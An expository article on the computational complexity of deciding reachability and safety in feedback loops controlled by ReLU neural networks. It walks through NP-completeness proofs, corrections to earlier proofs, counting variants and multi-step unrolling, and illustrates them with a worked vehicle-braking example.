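# The computational complexity of verifying reachability in systems controlled by neural networks

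## The reachability question and how its difficulty is measured

A neural-network control system is a feedback loop in which a neural network, called the controller, steers another system, called the plant, such as a vehicle, a drone or a pump. At each time step, the controller receives the plant's state (its position and speed, say) and computes a control input, and the plant moves to a new state. Engineers who want a guarantee about such a loop usually begin with the reachability question: can the loop ever get from a permitted starting state to a state that it should never enter? Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them, provides a way to measure how hard this question is. The difficulty depends heavily on how the question is worded, above all on how many time steps it covers.

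### The closed loop

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, set up the loop as follows. A state x is a list of d real numbers. The controller N maps a state to a list of c numbers, the control input. The plant P maps a state and a control input to the next state. From a starting state x₀ the system then runs through the states

xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, N(xₖ₋₁)), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

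The closed loop is the map that carries out one full time step, applying the controller and then the plant. Time is discrete here, so whatever happens between steps is ignored.

The controller is a feedforward network with ReLU activations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant (the bias), and either passes on the sum or applies the ReLU function max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero. Weights and biases are rational numbers, so an algorithm can take them as exact input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the usual convention, which is to write each number as a numerator and a denominator in binary.

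Two small networks in Bollig's lecture notes show why one cannot simply read a controller's behavior from its weights. The first has three ReLUs and weights of 0, 1 and −1, and it computes the larger of two numbers using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. The second has the same shape but weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, which looks like a rough maximum, but it is hard to tell from the weights what function it computes in general. Trained controllers resemble the second network and are far larger.

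The starting states and the target states each form a polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients. A box is a polyhedron, and so is everything on one side of a plane. The reachability problem is to decide, given N, P, an initial set X₀ and a target set, whether some x₀ in X₀ leads after some number of steps k to a state xₖ in the target set. For safety, the target is the set of bad states, and the system is safe if no initial state ever leads there. The safety problem is therefore the reachability problem with the yes and no answers swapped.

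### A vehicle approaching a bend

Suppose a vehicle drives along a road, with one tick per second. Its state is a pair (p, v), the position in metres and the speed in metres per second. The controller has a single ReLU:

N(p, v) = ½ · max(0, v − 10).

It does nothing at 10 m/s or below, and above that threshold it brakes away half of the excess. The plant is P((p, v), u) = (p + v, v − u). A bend starts at the 50-metre mark, and from there on a speed of 12 m/s or more is dangerous, so the unsafe set is the polyhedron p ≥ 50, v ≥ 12. The vehicle starts at p = 0 with any speed from 20 to 28 m/s. Two of the possible runs go like this:

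| Step | Position and speed, starting at 20 m/s | Position and speed, starting at 28 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 20 | 0, 28 |
| 1 | 20, 15 | 28, 19 |
| 2 | 35, 12.5 | 47, 14.5 |
| 3 | 47.5, 11.25 | 61.5, 12.25 |

The run from 28 m/s is in the unsafe set at step 3, so the answer to the reachability question is yes. The run from 20 m/s never enters the set, because its speed drops below 12 m/s before the bend and keeps falling towards 10. A tester who tried only 20, 22 and 24 m/s would find no unsafe run. The speed after three steps is 10 + (v₀ − 10)/8, which is at least 12 exactly when v₀ is at least 26, so the unsafe starting speeds are those from 26 to 28 m/s. This calculation covers infinitely many starting speeds at once, but only because the one ReLU stays on throughout, so the loop follows a single linear formula. A network with many ReLUs follows different formulas in different parts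 of the state space.

The answer also depends on the number of steps. In the example, no starting speed between 20 and 28 m/s reaches the unsafe set within two steps, but some do within three.

### How far ahead, and in what notation

The largest number of steps within which the target may be reached is the horizon, T. The literature studies a single step, a horizon T that comes as part of the input, and no horizon at all, where any finite number of steps will do. The case with T in the input splits in two according to how one writes T down. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, define the bounded problem in just this way, with T "encoded either in unary or in binary". (Their loop has no separate plant: the network's output is the next state. This amounts to a plant that returns its control input unchanged.)

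The notation used for the number of steps, T, matters because complexity theory measures the resources an algorithm uses against the length of its input, meaning the number of symbols needed to write the input down. Writing T = 1,000,000 takes seven digits in decimal, twenty in binary, and a million tally marks in unary. Decimal and binary lengths differ only by a constant factor, so theorists call both "binary".

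When T is a million, an algorithm that simulates the loop for T steps goes through a million rounds however T is written. That is only one round per input symbol if T is written as a million tally marks. In binary, T takes twenty digits, and the running time is exponential in the input length because each further digit doubles the number of rounds. A short binary input can therefore specify a very long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a 60-digit binary numeral exceeds the estimated age of the universe in seconds.

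The choice of notation depends on the horizon. Unary suits horizons short enough to simulate, while binary suits much longer ones, such as a year of operation for a controller that runs 100 steps a second, which is about 3.2 billion steps and a ten-digit number. The two problems can differ in difficulty, and a proof about one may not apply to the other. In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) proved their bounded-time theorems for T in unary and said they did not know the complexity for T in binary.

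### The complexity classes

A complexity class is the set of problems that some algorithm can solve within a given limit on a resource such as time or memory. The limit is a function of the input length n and must hold even for the worst input of that length. The baseline class, P, contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps, and theorists use it as their working definition of feasible.

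A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of data of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In the vehicle example, the starting speed 28 is a certificate because three steps of arithmetic confirm that the vehicle enters the unsafe set. For ReLU networks, the certificate is often instead a record of which ReLUs are on and which are off. "No" answers to a problem in NP need not have certificates. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate, whether or not the "yes" answers do.

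PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. An algorithm can reuse its memory, so it may run for much longer than polynomial time. EXPTIME, often written EXP, contains the problems solvable in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of a polynomial in n. NEXP is to EXPTIME as NP is to P. For a problem in NEXP, every yes answer has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

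These classes form a chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ NEXP,

with coNP alongside NP, between P and PSPACE. The inclusions are not hard to see. An algorithm can try all certificates of an NP problem one after another in the same patch of memory, so NP lies inside PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, and if it ever repeats one it loops forever, so any computation that finishes does so in exponential time. Certificates add nothing to polynomial memory, by a theorem that Walter Savitch proved in 1970: a machine that may guess as it goes can solve no more problems in polynomial space than one that may not.

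How many of the inclusions are strict is mostly conjecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorems from the 1960s and 1970s establish that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME and that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP. At least one of the three inclusions between P and EXPTIME must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which. Theorists expect all three to be strict, and NP and coNP to differ. In late November 2026, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*, most computer scientists still expected P and NP to differ, but the question remained open.

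Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture that month. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. Even if the proofs are correct, they do not settle whether P equals NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof, according to the company.

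A problem outside P may still be solvable in less than exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that an NP-complete problem such as 3-SAT (defined below) needs fully exponential time, is therefore a stronger conjecture than that such problems are outside P. In *Another AI Breakthrough*, a personal blog post and a weak source, Twyman repeats a claim that an AI system has found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. The claim is still awaiting expert review.

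Some problems fall outside all these classes because they are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. Some undecidable problems are semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists which halts on every yes instance but may run forever on a no instance. The obvious method for checking reachability with no horizon and a single starting state is an algorithm of this kind. It computes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and stops when one of them lies in the target set. This method never stops for the vehicle that starts at 20 m/s. A person can see that the speed only falls and end the search, but that argument is specific to this loop, and undecidability means that no general procedure can find such an argument in every case.

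### Hardness, completeness and tight bounds

An algorithm or a scheme of certificates places a problem in a complexity class and so gives an upper bound on its difficulty. A lower bound requires a reduction, which is a polynomial-time translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves yes and no answers. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B would give a fast one for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

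A standard example translates 3-SAT into the independent-set problem. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "p or not-q or r". The independent-set problem gives a set of points, some joined by lines, and asks whether one can pick m points with no line between any two of them. The translation draws a triangle for each clause, labels its corners with the clause's three parts, joins any two corners that contradict each other (p and not-p), and sets m to the number of clauses. Any valid choice of m points must include exactly one corner from each triangle and no two that contradict each other, so one exists exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. Theorists call building blocks like these triangles gadgets, and in hardness proofs for closed loops the gadgets consist of ReLUs.

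A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Reductions can be chained, so a proof of NP-hardness needs only one reduction, from any problem already known to be NP-hard. Hardness gives a lower bound on a problem's difficulty and membership gives an upper bound, and the bound is tight when both are for the same class. If a problem is known only to be NP-hard and in PSPACE, its difficulty could be anywhere between the two.

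A lower bound proved for one family of systems also holds for any larger family that contains it, while an upper bound also holds for any smaller family within it. Researchers proving hardness therefore look for the simplest plant they can find. Schilling and Zimmermann use one that returns its control input as the new state, and any hardness they establish for it holds for every class of plants that includes it. These results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that a given controller is one of the hard instances.

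A reduction preserves no answers as well as yes answers, so it also reduces the complement of one problem to the complement of the other. If some version of reachability is NP-complete, the matching safety problem is therefore coNP-complete. An engineer can then show that a system is unsafe with a short certificate, such as a suitable starting state, but unless NP equals coNP, no scheme gives every safe system a short, easily checked proof of safety. For PSPACE and EXPTIME, taking complements makes no difference, because an algorithm that always halts can flip its answer. If reachability is semi-decidable but undecidable, however, safety is not even semi-decidable, since otherwise running the two procedures side by side until one halts would decide reachability.

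The complement of "some start reaches the target" is "every start avoids it". This is easy to confuse with "every start reaches it", the requirement for a vehicle that should always end up in its parking bay. Bazille and colleagues treat the question of whether every start reaches the target as a separate problem, which they call control.

### Other choices that can change the answer

The horizon is not the only thing to settle before the question has a definite complexity. One also has to say what kind of numbers the loop works with. In exact arithmetic the speeds from the 20 m/s start run 15, 12.5, 11.25, 10.625, and each further step adds a binary digit after the point. After about fifty steps the exact value no longer fits into a standard 64-bit floating-point number. Bazille and colleagues model finite precision by rounding every coordinate down to a multiple of ε = 2⁻ⁿ after each step,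 which leaves a bounded state space with only finitely many points. Rounding can reverse the verdict on an individual run. From 25 m/s the exact speed at step 3 is 11.875, which is safe. Round each speed up to a whole number and the run goes 25, 18, 14, 12, with the vehicle at 57 metres and in the unsafe set. (Bazille and colleagues note that the direction of rounding does not affect the complexity of the problem as a whole.)

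With a single starting state, one can just run the loop, but a region contains infinitely many starting states to search. Regions are hard to avoid in practice because sensors have tolerances, and Bournez and colleagues point out that the standard format for verification tools already specifies a box of inputs.

The type of plant also matters. The vehicle's plant is linear. Schilling and Zimmermann also consider plants that switch between several linear modes, which can express the dynamics of an adaptive cruise control. But many physical systems are nonlinear, with dynamics that involve products or sines of the state variables.

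Everything so far has also assumed that the state and the control input determine the next state. Schilling and Zimmermann consider only such deterministic plants. In a branching environment, several next states are possible, for example because of wind or another driver. Suppose the road may slope, adding between 0 and 1 m/s to the vehicle's speed each second. On the flat road, the vehicle starting at 20 m/s stayed safe forever. If the slope adds the full 1 m/s every second, its speed drops to 16, 14 and then 13 m/s, and at step 3 it is exactly at the 50-metre mark and going too fast.

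## One step through a ReLU network

The simplest version of the problem covers a single step and leaves out the plant. Given a ReLU network N, a polyhedron of inputs and a polyhedron of outputs, the task is to decide whether N maps some input in the first polyhedron to an output in the second. This problem is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed this in *Reluplex*, which introduced a solver for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) agreed, but found and corrected errors in the earlier proofs of both the upper and the lower bound. They extended the results in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

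### Activation patterns as certificates

The upper bound relies on linear programming. A linear program is a list of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, and a polynomial-time algorithm either finds values that satisfy all of them or determines that none exist. The weighted sums in a ReLU network are linear equations, but the ReLU itself, y = max(0, s), is not linear. It becomes linear once we know whether the ReLU is on (s ≥ 0 and y = s) or off (s ≤ 0 and y = 0). An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU in the network is on or off, so fixing a pattern turns the whole question into one linear program.

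Take the small network from Bollig's notes that computes the larger of two numbers. Its three ReLUs produce a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₂) and c = max(0, −x₂), and its output is y = a + b − c. Suppose x₁ may lie between 0 and 1, x₂ between 0 and 2, and the target is y ≥ 3/2. There are eight patterns. The pattern off, on, off gives

x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, a = 0; x₂ ≥ 0, b = x₂; −x₂ ≤ 0, c = 0; y = a + b − c ≥ 3/2,

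which x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3/2 satisfy, so the answer is yes. The pattern on, on, off makes y equal to x₁, which is at most 1, and its linear program has no solution. The other six patterns force x₂ to be 0 and fail for the same reason.

The activation pattern is therefore a certificate, with one bit per ReLU. An algorithm checks it by writing down and solving the linear program, whose size is proportional to that of the network and the two polyhedra. If a suitable input exists, running the network on it and recording which ReLUs are on gives a pattern that passes the check. Conversely, any solution of the linear program contains a suitable input. A ReLU whose sum is exactly zero can count as on or off, since its output is zero both ways.

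Sälzer and Lange extend the argument to every piecewise-linear activation, one made of finitely many straight pieces. The certificate then specifies which piece each neuron uses. If the function jumps between two pieces, the linear program needs a strict inequality, which linear programs do not allow. They instead require the neuron's input to be at most the breakpoint plus z, minimize z, and check that the minimum is negative.

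The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. With ten ReLUs there are 1,024 patterns, so solving 1,024 linear programs decides the question, however many inputs and purely linear neurons the network has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed bound on the number of ReLUs. With no ReLUs, as Bollig notes, one linear program is enough.

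Practical solvers avoid listing all the patterns. One common method is to make each on/off bit a variable, which gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with incoming sum s and output y, the constraints are

s = y − t, y ≥ 0, t ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − z), t ≤ Mz, with z equal to 0 or 1.

Setting z = 0 forces t to be 0, so y = s and the ReLU is on. Setting z = 1 forces y to be 0, so the ReLU is off. M has to be at least as large as |s| for every value s can take. Sälzer and Lange point out that such a constant is guaranteed to exist only if the input polyhedron bounds every coordinate, so the MILP translation does not cover every case that the pattern argument covers.

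### Why not use the input itself?

A more obvious certificate is the input itself. Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess an input, run it through the network, and check that the output is in the target. In the vehicle example, the starting speed of 28 m/s was such a certificate.

A certificate must have polynomial length, but inputs are real numbers. Many suitable inputs have infinitely many digits, and others have finitely many but still too many for such a certificate. The argument works only if, whenever suitable inputs exist, at least one of them is short. Sälzer and Lange found no proof of this in the 2017 paper, and they say the extended version that Katz and colleagues published in 2021 has the same gap.

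The missing step matters, because the corresponding claim is false for other kinds of network. If a neuron could square its input, a target of y = 2 would leave only √2 and −√2 as suitable inputs, and neither has a finite expansion. (Smooth activations, which raise this problem, have a section of their own below.)

The claim is true for ReLU networks, and the proof uses activation patterns. The linear program for a pattern has rational coefficients, and by a standard theorem, if such a program has a solution, it has one whose number of digits is polynomial in the program's size. Sälzer and Lange conclude that every yes instance has a short input, so Katz and colleagues' certificate works.

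### From a logical formula to a network

The lower bound comes from a reduction from 3-SAT. Consider a formula with two clauses:

(p or q or r) and (not-p or not-q or r).

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literal p contributes the value p to its clause, and not-p contributes 1 − p. Each clause gets the gadget

1 − ReLU(1 − sum of its three literals).

If all three literals are 0, the gadget outputs 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The gadget's output never exceeds 1 because a ReLU's output is never negative. The network adds the outputs of the clause gadgets to get y, so with two clauses, y = 2 exactly when both gadgets output 1.

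This would complete the reduction if the inputs could only be 0 or 1, but the network accepts any real number. An input polyhedron cannot enforce the restriction either, since every polyhedron that contains two points also contains the line segment between them. Sälzer and Lange therefore have the network itself check each input, with the gadget

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

Below ½ this equals −x, and from ½ upwards it equals x − 1, so it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The network has one such output for every variable, and the target requires all of them to be 0 and y to be 2. Three inputs show how the two gadgets work together:

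| Input (p, q, r) | First clause | Second clause | y | bool outputs | In target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1) = 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 − ReLU(1 − 2) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 0) = 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1½) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1½) = 1 | 2 | −½, −½, −½ | No |

The assignment in the first row satisfies the formula. In the second row p and q are both true and r is false, so the second clause fails. The third row is not a truth assignment, but it passes both clause gadgets, and only the bool gadgets keep it out of the target.

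The same construction works for n variables and m clauses. A satisfying assignment, written as zeros and ones, reaches the target. Conversely, any input that reaches the target consists of zeros and ones because the bool outputs are 0, and it satisfies every clause because y = m. The network has 2n + m ReLUs, so an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time.

The original proof by Katz and colleagues followed the same plan but used a different gadget to check inputs. For a small constant ε, the gadget computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1). Katz and colleagues claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and ε exactly when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange give x = 2ε as a counterexample, where the gadget outputs 0 although x is not within ε of 0 or 1. The check doesn't exclude any x between 0 and 1, because the output is always between 0 and ε.

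This breaks the reduction. If every variable is set to ½, every literal is also ½, each clause sums to 1½, and every clause gadget outputs 1. With the original check, every formula would therefore translate to a yes instance, satisfiable or not. Replacing that check with bool fixes the problem. Katz and colleagues corrected this part of the proof slightly differently in their 2021 version.

Another proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), used the sign function and treated every negative number as "false". Sälzer and Lange show that this fails because two negative numbers can end up with different signs when the same number is added to both. For example, adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1. They did not try to repair the proof because doing so would not have led to a new result.

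### How little the reduction needs

The network above is already shallow, and Sälzer and Lange reduce it to one hidden layer and a single output. They let the variable checks and the clauses feed into one sum:

y = Σ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals).

The first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the clauses. The input box restricts every xᵢ to between 0 and 1, and the target is y = n/2. Inside the box, each variable contributes at most ½, and it contributes ½ only at 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts a positive amount unless its literals add up to at least 1. So y can reach n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. For the two-clause formula, the target is 1½. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 1½, (1, 1, 0) gives ½, and (½, ½, ½) gives 0. The box is needed because a variable set to 2 would contribute 1½ and could make up for a failed clause.

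The difficulty does not depend on testing whether an output equals exactly n/2, a test that an engineer might object appears in no real specification. Assume that every clause has three different variables, which leaves 3-SAT NP-complete. If the formula is unsatisfiable, y is at most n/2 − 1 everywhere in the box. To see this, take any input and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded assignment must violate some clause. Let s be the total distance that this clause's three variables moved in the rounding. Before rounding, the clause's literals added up to s, so the clause subtracts at least 1 − s. The three variables together contribute s less than their maximum, so the total loss is at least 1. The largest possible output is therefore n/2 for a satisfiable formula and at most n/2 − 1 for an unsatisfiable one, so computing it even to within 0.4 would solve 3-SAT.

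Limiting how the neurons connect doesn't make the problem easy either. Sälzer and Lange prove that it stays NP-hard if every ReLU has only one input with a nonzero weight, as long as the network may also contain linear neurons. If all neurons are ReLUs, two nonzero inputs per neuron are enough. The clause gadget then becomes a nested expression,

ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − x₃)),

which again gives 0 when all three literals are 0 and 1 when at least one is 1. In general, one can replace a linear neuron by two ReLUs, because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), so hardness does not depend on mixing the two types.

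These constructions use weights such as −1, ½ and 1, but hardness does not require this particular combination. Sälzer and Lange show that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. Their proof adapts the encoding of true and false to the available weights. When c and d are both 1, for example, the gadget 1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) equals 1 − |x|, which is zero at −1 and 1, so these two values stand for false and true. The networks in this proof have eight layers and two inputs per variable, one for x and one for −x.

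If c and d are equal and the input polyhedron need not be a box, the zero weight is also unnecessary, and the two values −c and c suffice. A zero weight makes a neuron ignore an input. Giving x and −x equal weights has the same effect because they cancel, but this requires an input condition that makes one coordinate the negative of the other.

The reduction also works for the leaky ReLU, which returns x for positive x and, for example, 0.1x for negative x. This function equals 0.1x + 0.9·ReLU(x), so a leaky ReLU and a linear neuron together can reproduce an ordinary ReLU. Wurm (2023) proved more generally, in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, that the problem is NP-complete for every nonlinear activation that is piecewise linear with rational coefficients.

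Sälzer and Lange take their results as a sign that useful classes of networks with a polynomial-time reachability problem are unlikely to exist. The results support this for restrictions on depth, output size and weights. They are weaker evidence about restrictions on the number of inputs, because each construction needs at least one input per logical variable. A controller that reads four sensors cannot encode a formula with a thousand variables in this way, and fixing the number of inputs changes the complexity, as the section on restrictions explains.

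### Adding the plant

A control step also includes the plant. For a linear plant, the next state is Ax + Bu, where u = N(x) and A and B are fixed matrices. A slightly larger network can compute this full closed-loop step. It runs the controller's layers, carries a copy of x alongside them, and ends with a linear layer that computes Ax + Bu. Copying x takes one linear neuron per coordinate in each layer, or two ReLUs if the network has no linear neurons. The larger network's size is polynomial in the sizes of the controller and the plant.

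A network with one ReLU, h = max(0, v − 10), models one second of motion for the vehicle approaching a bend. Its outputs are the new position, p + v, and the new speed, v − ½h. Suppose the position p is now between 30 and 40 metres and the speed v is between 14 and 18 m/s. Can the vehicle be at or beyond the 50-metre mark at 12 m/s or more after one second? If the ReLU is off, v is at most 10, which contradicts the starting speeds. If it is on, the new speed is ½v + 5, and the linear program's constraints are p + v ≥ 50, ½v + 5 ≥ 12 and the starting bounds on p and v. The state p = 36, v = 14 satisfies them and leads to exactly 50 metres and 12 m/s, so the answer is yes.

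A piecewise-affine plant switches between several modes, each with its own affine formula (a linear one plus a constant). Suppose the vehicle's brakes lose a fifth of their force above 20 m/s, so the new speed is v − u up to 20 m/s and v − 0.8u above it. With u = 5, the new speed jumps from 15 to 16 m/s as v passes 20. No ReLU network can reproduce this plant exactly, since ReLU networks compute continuous functions. But the certificate can record the mode along with the activation pattern, and the linear program then includes the mode's speed range and formula. The extra variable z handles the strict inequality v > 20, as before.

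Bollig describes a logical language that covers all of this. Its formulas combine linear inequalities over real variables using "and" and "or". A ReLU can be written as an "or" between its two cases, and a plant with five modes as an "or" between five cases. Deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given formula is NP-complete.

The lower bound holds even for a plant that returns its control input as the new state. The network from the hardness proof has one output, but a state with n coordinates requires n, so we add n − 1 outputs that are always zero. The problem is just as hard for the more realistic plant x + u, which adds the control input to the state, because the controller can subtract x from its original output and the plant then adds it back. One-step reachability for a neural-network control system with a linear or piecewise-affine plant is therefore NP-complete, like reachability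 for the network alone.

### Every input, and how many

Engineers often want to know whether all permitted inputs lead to acceptable outputs. Sälzer and Lange note that this universal version of the problem is coNP-complete, as does Bollig. A "no" answer has a short certificate, consisting of an activation pattern and one target inequality that some input violates. One can reuse the single-output network to prove hardness, since "y is at most n/2 − 1 for every input in the box" holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. So over a single step, "every start avoids the bad set" and "every start ends up in the good set" are both coNP-complete. Sälzer and Lange leave open the case where the two kinds of quantifier alternate, as in "for every value of these inputs there is a value of those".

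One can also ask how many inputs violate a specification. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced this problem in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, assuming that the inputs lie on a finite grid so that the violations can be counted. One of their examples is a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1. A grid with spacing 0.01 has 10,201 points, and 8,951 of them violate the specification. A yes-or-no verifier would return "unsafe" for this network, as it would if only one point violated the specification.

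The complexity class for such counting problems is #P (read "sharp P"), where the task is to count the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is #P-complete. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete too, arguing that the reduction from 3-SAT matches satisfying assignments with violating inputs one to one. They cite the 2017 proof for this. That proof's faulty gadget also lets fractional inputs through, but the match is exact with the corrected gadget. The two-clause formula above has six satisfying assignments (all except (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)), and exactly six inputs reach the target.

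Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to controllers with memory. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes its past observations and is updated at every step. They show that computing the share of possible hidden states that would lead to an undesired action, given the current observation, is #P-hard with a horizon of one step. If the observation is fixed and the hidden state is treated as the input, the recurrent network becomes an ordinary feedforward network, so hardness follows from the earlier result.

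Hidden states are real numbers, however, so the quantity is a volume, not a count. The proof sketch treats the two as equivalent, which needs an extra step because isolated points have volume zero however many there are. A small change to the single-output network supplies that step. The change doubles the literals in the clause terms, so that each term becomes ReLU(1 − 2 × sum of the literals), and relaxes the target to y ≥ n/2 − ¼. Around a satisfying assignment, every clause has a literal of at least ½, so all the clause terms vanish, and the inputs that reach the target are those whose coordinates differ from the assignment by at most ¼ in total. Around any other assignment, y is at most n/2 − ½, so no input reaches the target. Each satisfying assignment thus adds a corner of volume (¼)ⁿ/n! to the target region, which is 1/384 for three variables. The six assignments of the example give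 a volume of 1/64, and anyone who can compute this volume can recover the count by dividing it by 1/384.

Exact computation is infeasible in general, so Marzari and Marchesini estimate the share by sampling, after training a classifier to discard hidden states that no history could produce. They tested this on controllers that steer an agent through a grid with obstacles. On a 4 × 4 grid, an existing exact method took 223 seconds and found a violation rate of 1.44 percent. A million samples gave 1.42 percent in about 0.03 seconds, with an error bound of one percentage point at 99 percent confidence. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method did not finish within 45 minutes, while sampling took about as long as it had on the smaller grid.

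These estimates are consistent with the hardness results, because an error of one percentage point is too large to rule out violations. In the construction with corners, a formula with 20 variables and one satisfying assignment gives a target region that occupies less than 10⁻³⁰ of the box's volume. A million random samples would almost certainly miss this region and give an estimate of zero, even though the network is unsafe.

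## A fixed number of steps, written out in full

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) studied reachability for loops that run for several steps, with the result of each step fed into the next. As far as they knew, every other verification tool at the time handled only a network on its own. They call the controller an agent and the plant an environment. The agent is a ReLU network that reads the full state and has no memory. The environment can be any plant that linear constraints over real and integer variables can describe, which allows several modes and jumps between them.

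One of their examples is a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10. Its state is its position p and velocity v, and the controller applies a force a between −1 and 1 newton for one second. The next state is (p + v + a/2, v + a), unless this would take the cart off the track, in which case it stops at that end with velocity 0. If the controller always applies a = 1, a cart starting from rest at 0 is at 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 after the first four steps, and the fifth step takes it to the end of the track. The target p = 10 is therefore reachable after five steps but not after four.

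### Four questions about the loop

Akintunde and colleagues pose four decision problems for these systems.

| Question | Bound they prove |
|---|---|
| Does some start lead to the target in one step? | NP-complete |
| Does some start lead to the target after exactly n steps? | NP-complete |
| Does some start make the controller choose an action from a given set after n steps? | NP-complete |
| Does some start lead to the target after any finite number of steps? | None |

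The question about actions is useful because many safety rules concern what a controller does, such as how hard it may brake. When n = 0, it involves no plant and is the same as the question about a single network in the previous section. In the example of the vehicle approaching a bend, the controller can slow the vehicle by 8 m/s or more in one second at n = 0, since it slows it by 9 m/s when the speed is 28 m/s, but not at n = 1, when the speed is at most 19 m/s and the reduction is at most 4.5 m/s.

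For an unlimited number of steps, Akintunde and colleagues give a procedure but no complexity bound. It computes the set of states reachable within n steps for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until another step adds no new states. The set is then complete, and comparing it with the target shows whether the target is reachable. But the set may keep growing forever. The vehicle's position increases at every step, so the procedure never finishes on that loop, even from the safe starting speed of 20 m/s. The next section explains why no procedure can always succeed.

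The NP-completeness proof in the 2018 paper is only a sketch. It uses the starting state as the certificate and borrows the 2017 reduction from 3-SAT, so it has both gaps that Sälzer and Lange later repaired. It also does not specify whether n is written in unary or binary, and the result depends on this.

### T copies of the loop

As the previous section showed, one network N can compute a full step of a loop with a linear plant. Connecting the outputs of one copy of N to the inputs of a second gives a network that computes two steps. T copies connected this way form a single feedforward network that computes T steps and has size T × |N|, where |N| is the size of N. This construction, called unrolling, turns T-step reachability into one-step reachability for a larger network.

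If T is written in unary, the input contains T symbols, so T × |N| is at most the square of the input's length. The translation therefore takes polynomial time, and the problem is in NP. The certificate consists of T activation patterns, one for each copy, and if the plant is piecewise affine, it also includes the plant's mode at each step. Checking the certificate means solving one linear program in which every copy has its own variables but the same coefficients. If the question is whether the loop reaches the target within T steps rather than after exactly T, the certificate also specifies the step. The one-step lower bound still applies because T = 1 is a permitted horizon.

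The starting state also works as a certificate, because the linear program guarantees a valid start with polynomially many digits. Simulating the loop exactly adds a bounded number of digits per step (one binary digit in the vehicle example), so the numbers stay short enough over T steps to check in polynomial time, again provided that T is in unary.

For a controller with 10 hidden ReLUs and a horizon of 20 steps, the certificate has 200 bits. Checking it requires solving a linear program for 200 ReLUs, which takes a fraction of a second. But there are up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is too many to try them all. Going from 20 steps to 40 doubles the length of the certificate and squares the number of patterns.

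This number is an upper limit, since many patterns require contradictory conditions. The vehicle's single ReLU has eight patterns over three steps, but a speed above 10 m/s stays above 10, so only "on, on, on" occurs. The number of patterns that can occur depends on the network and the set of starting states, and in bad cases it is exponential.

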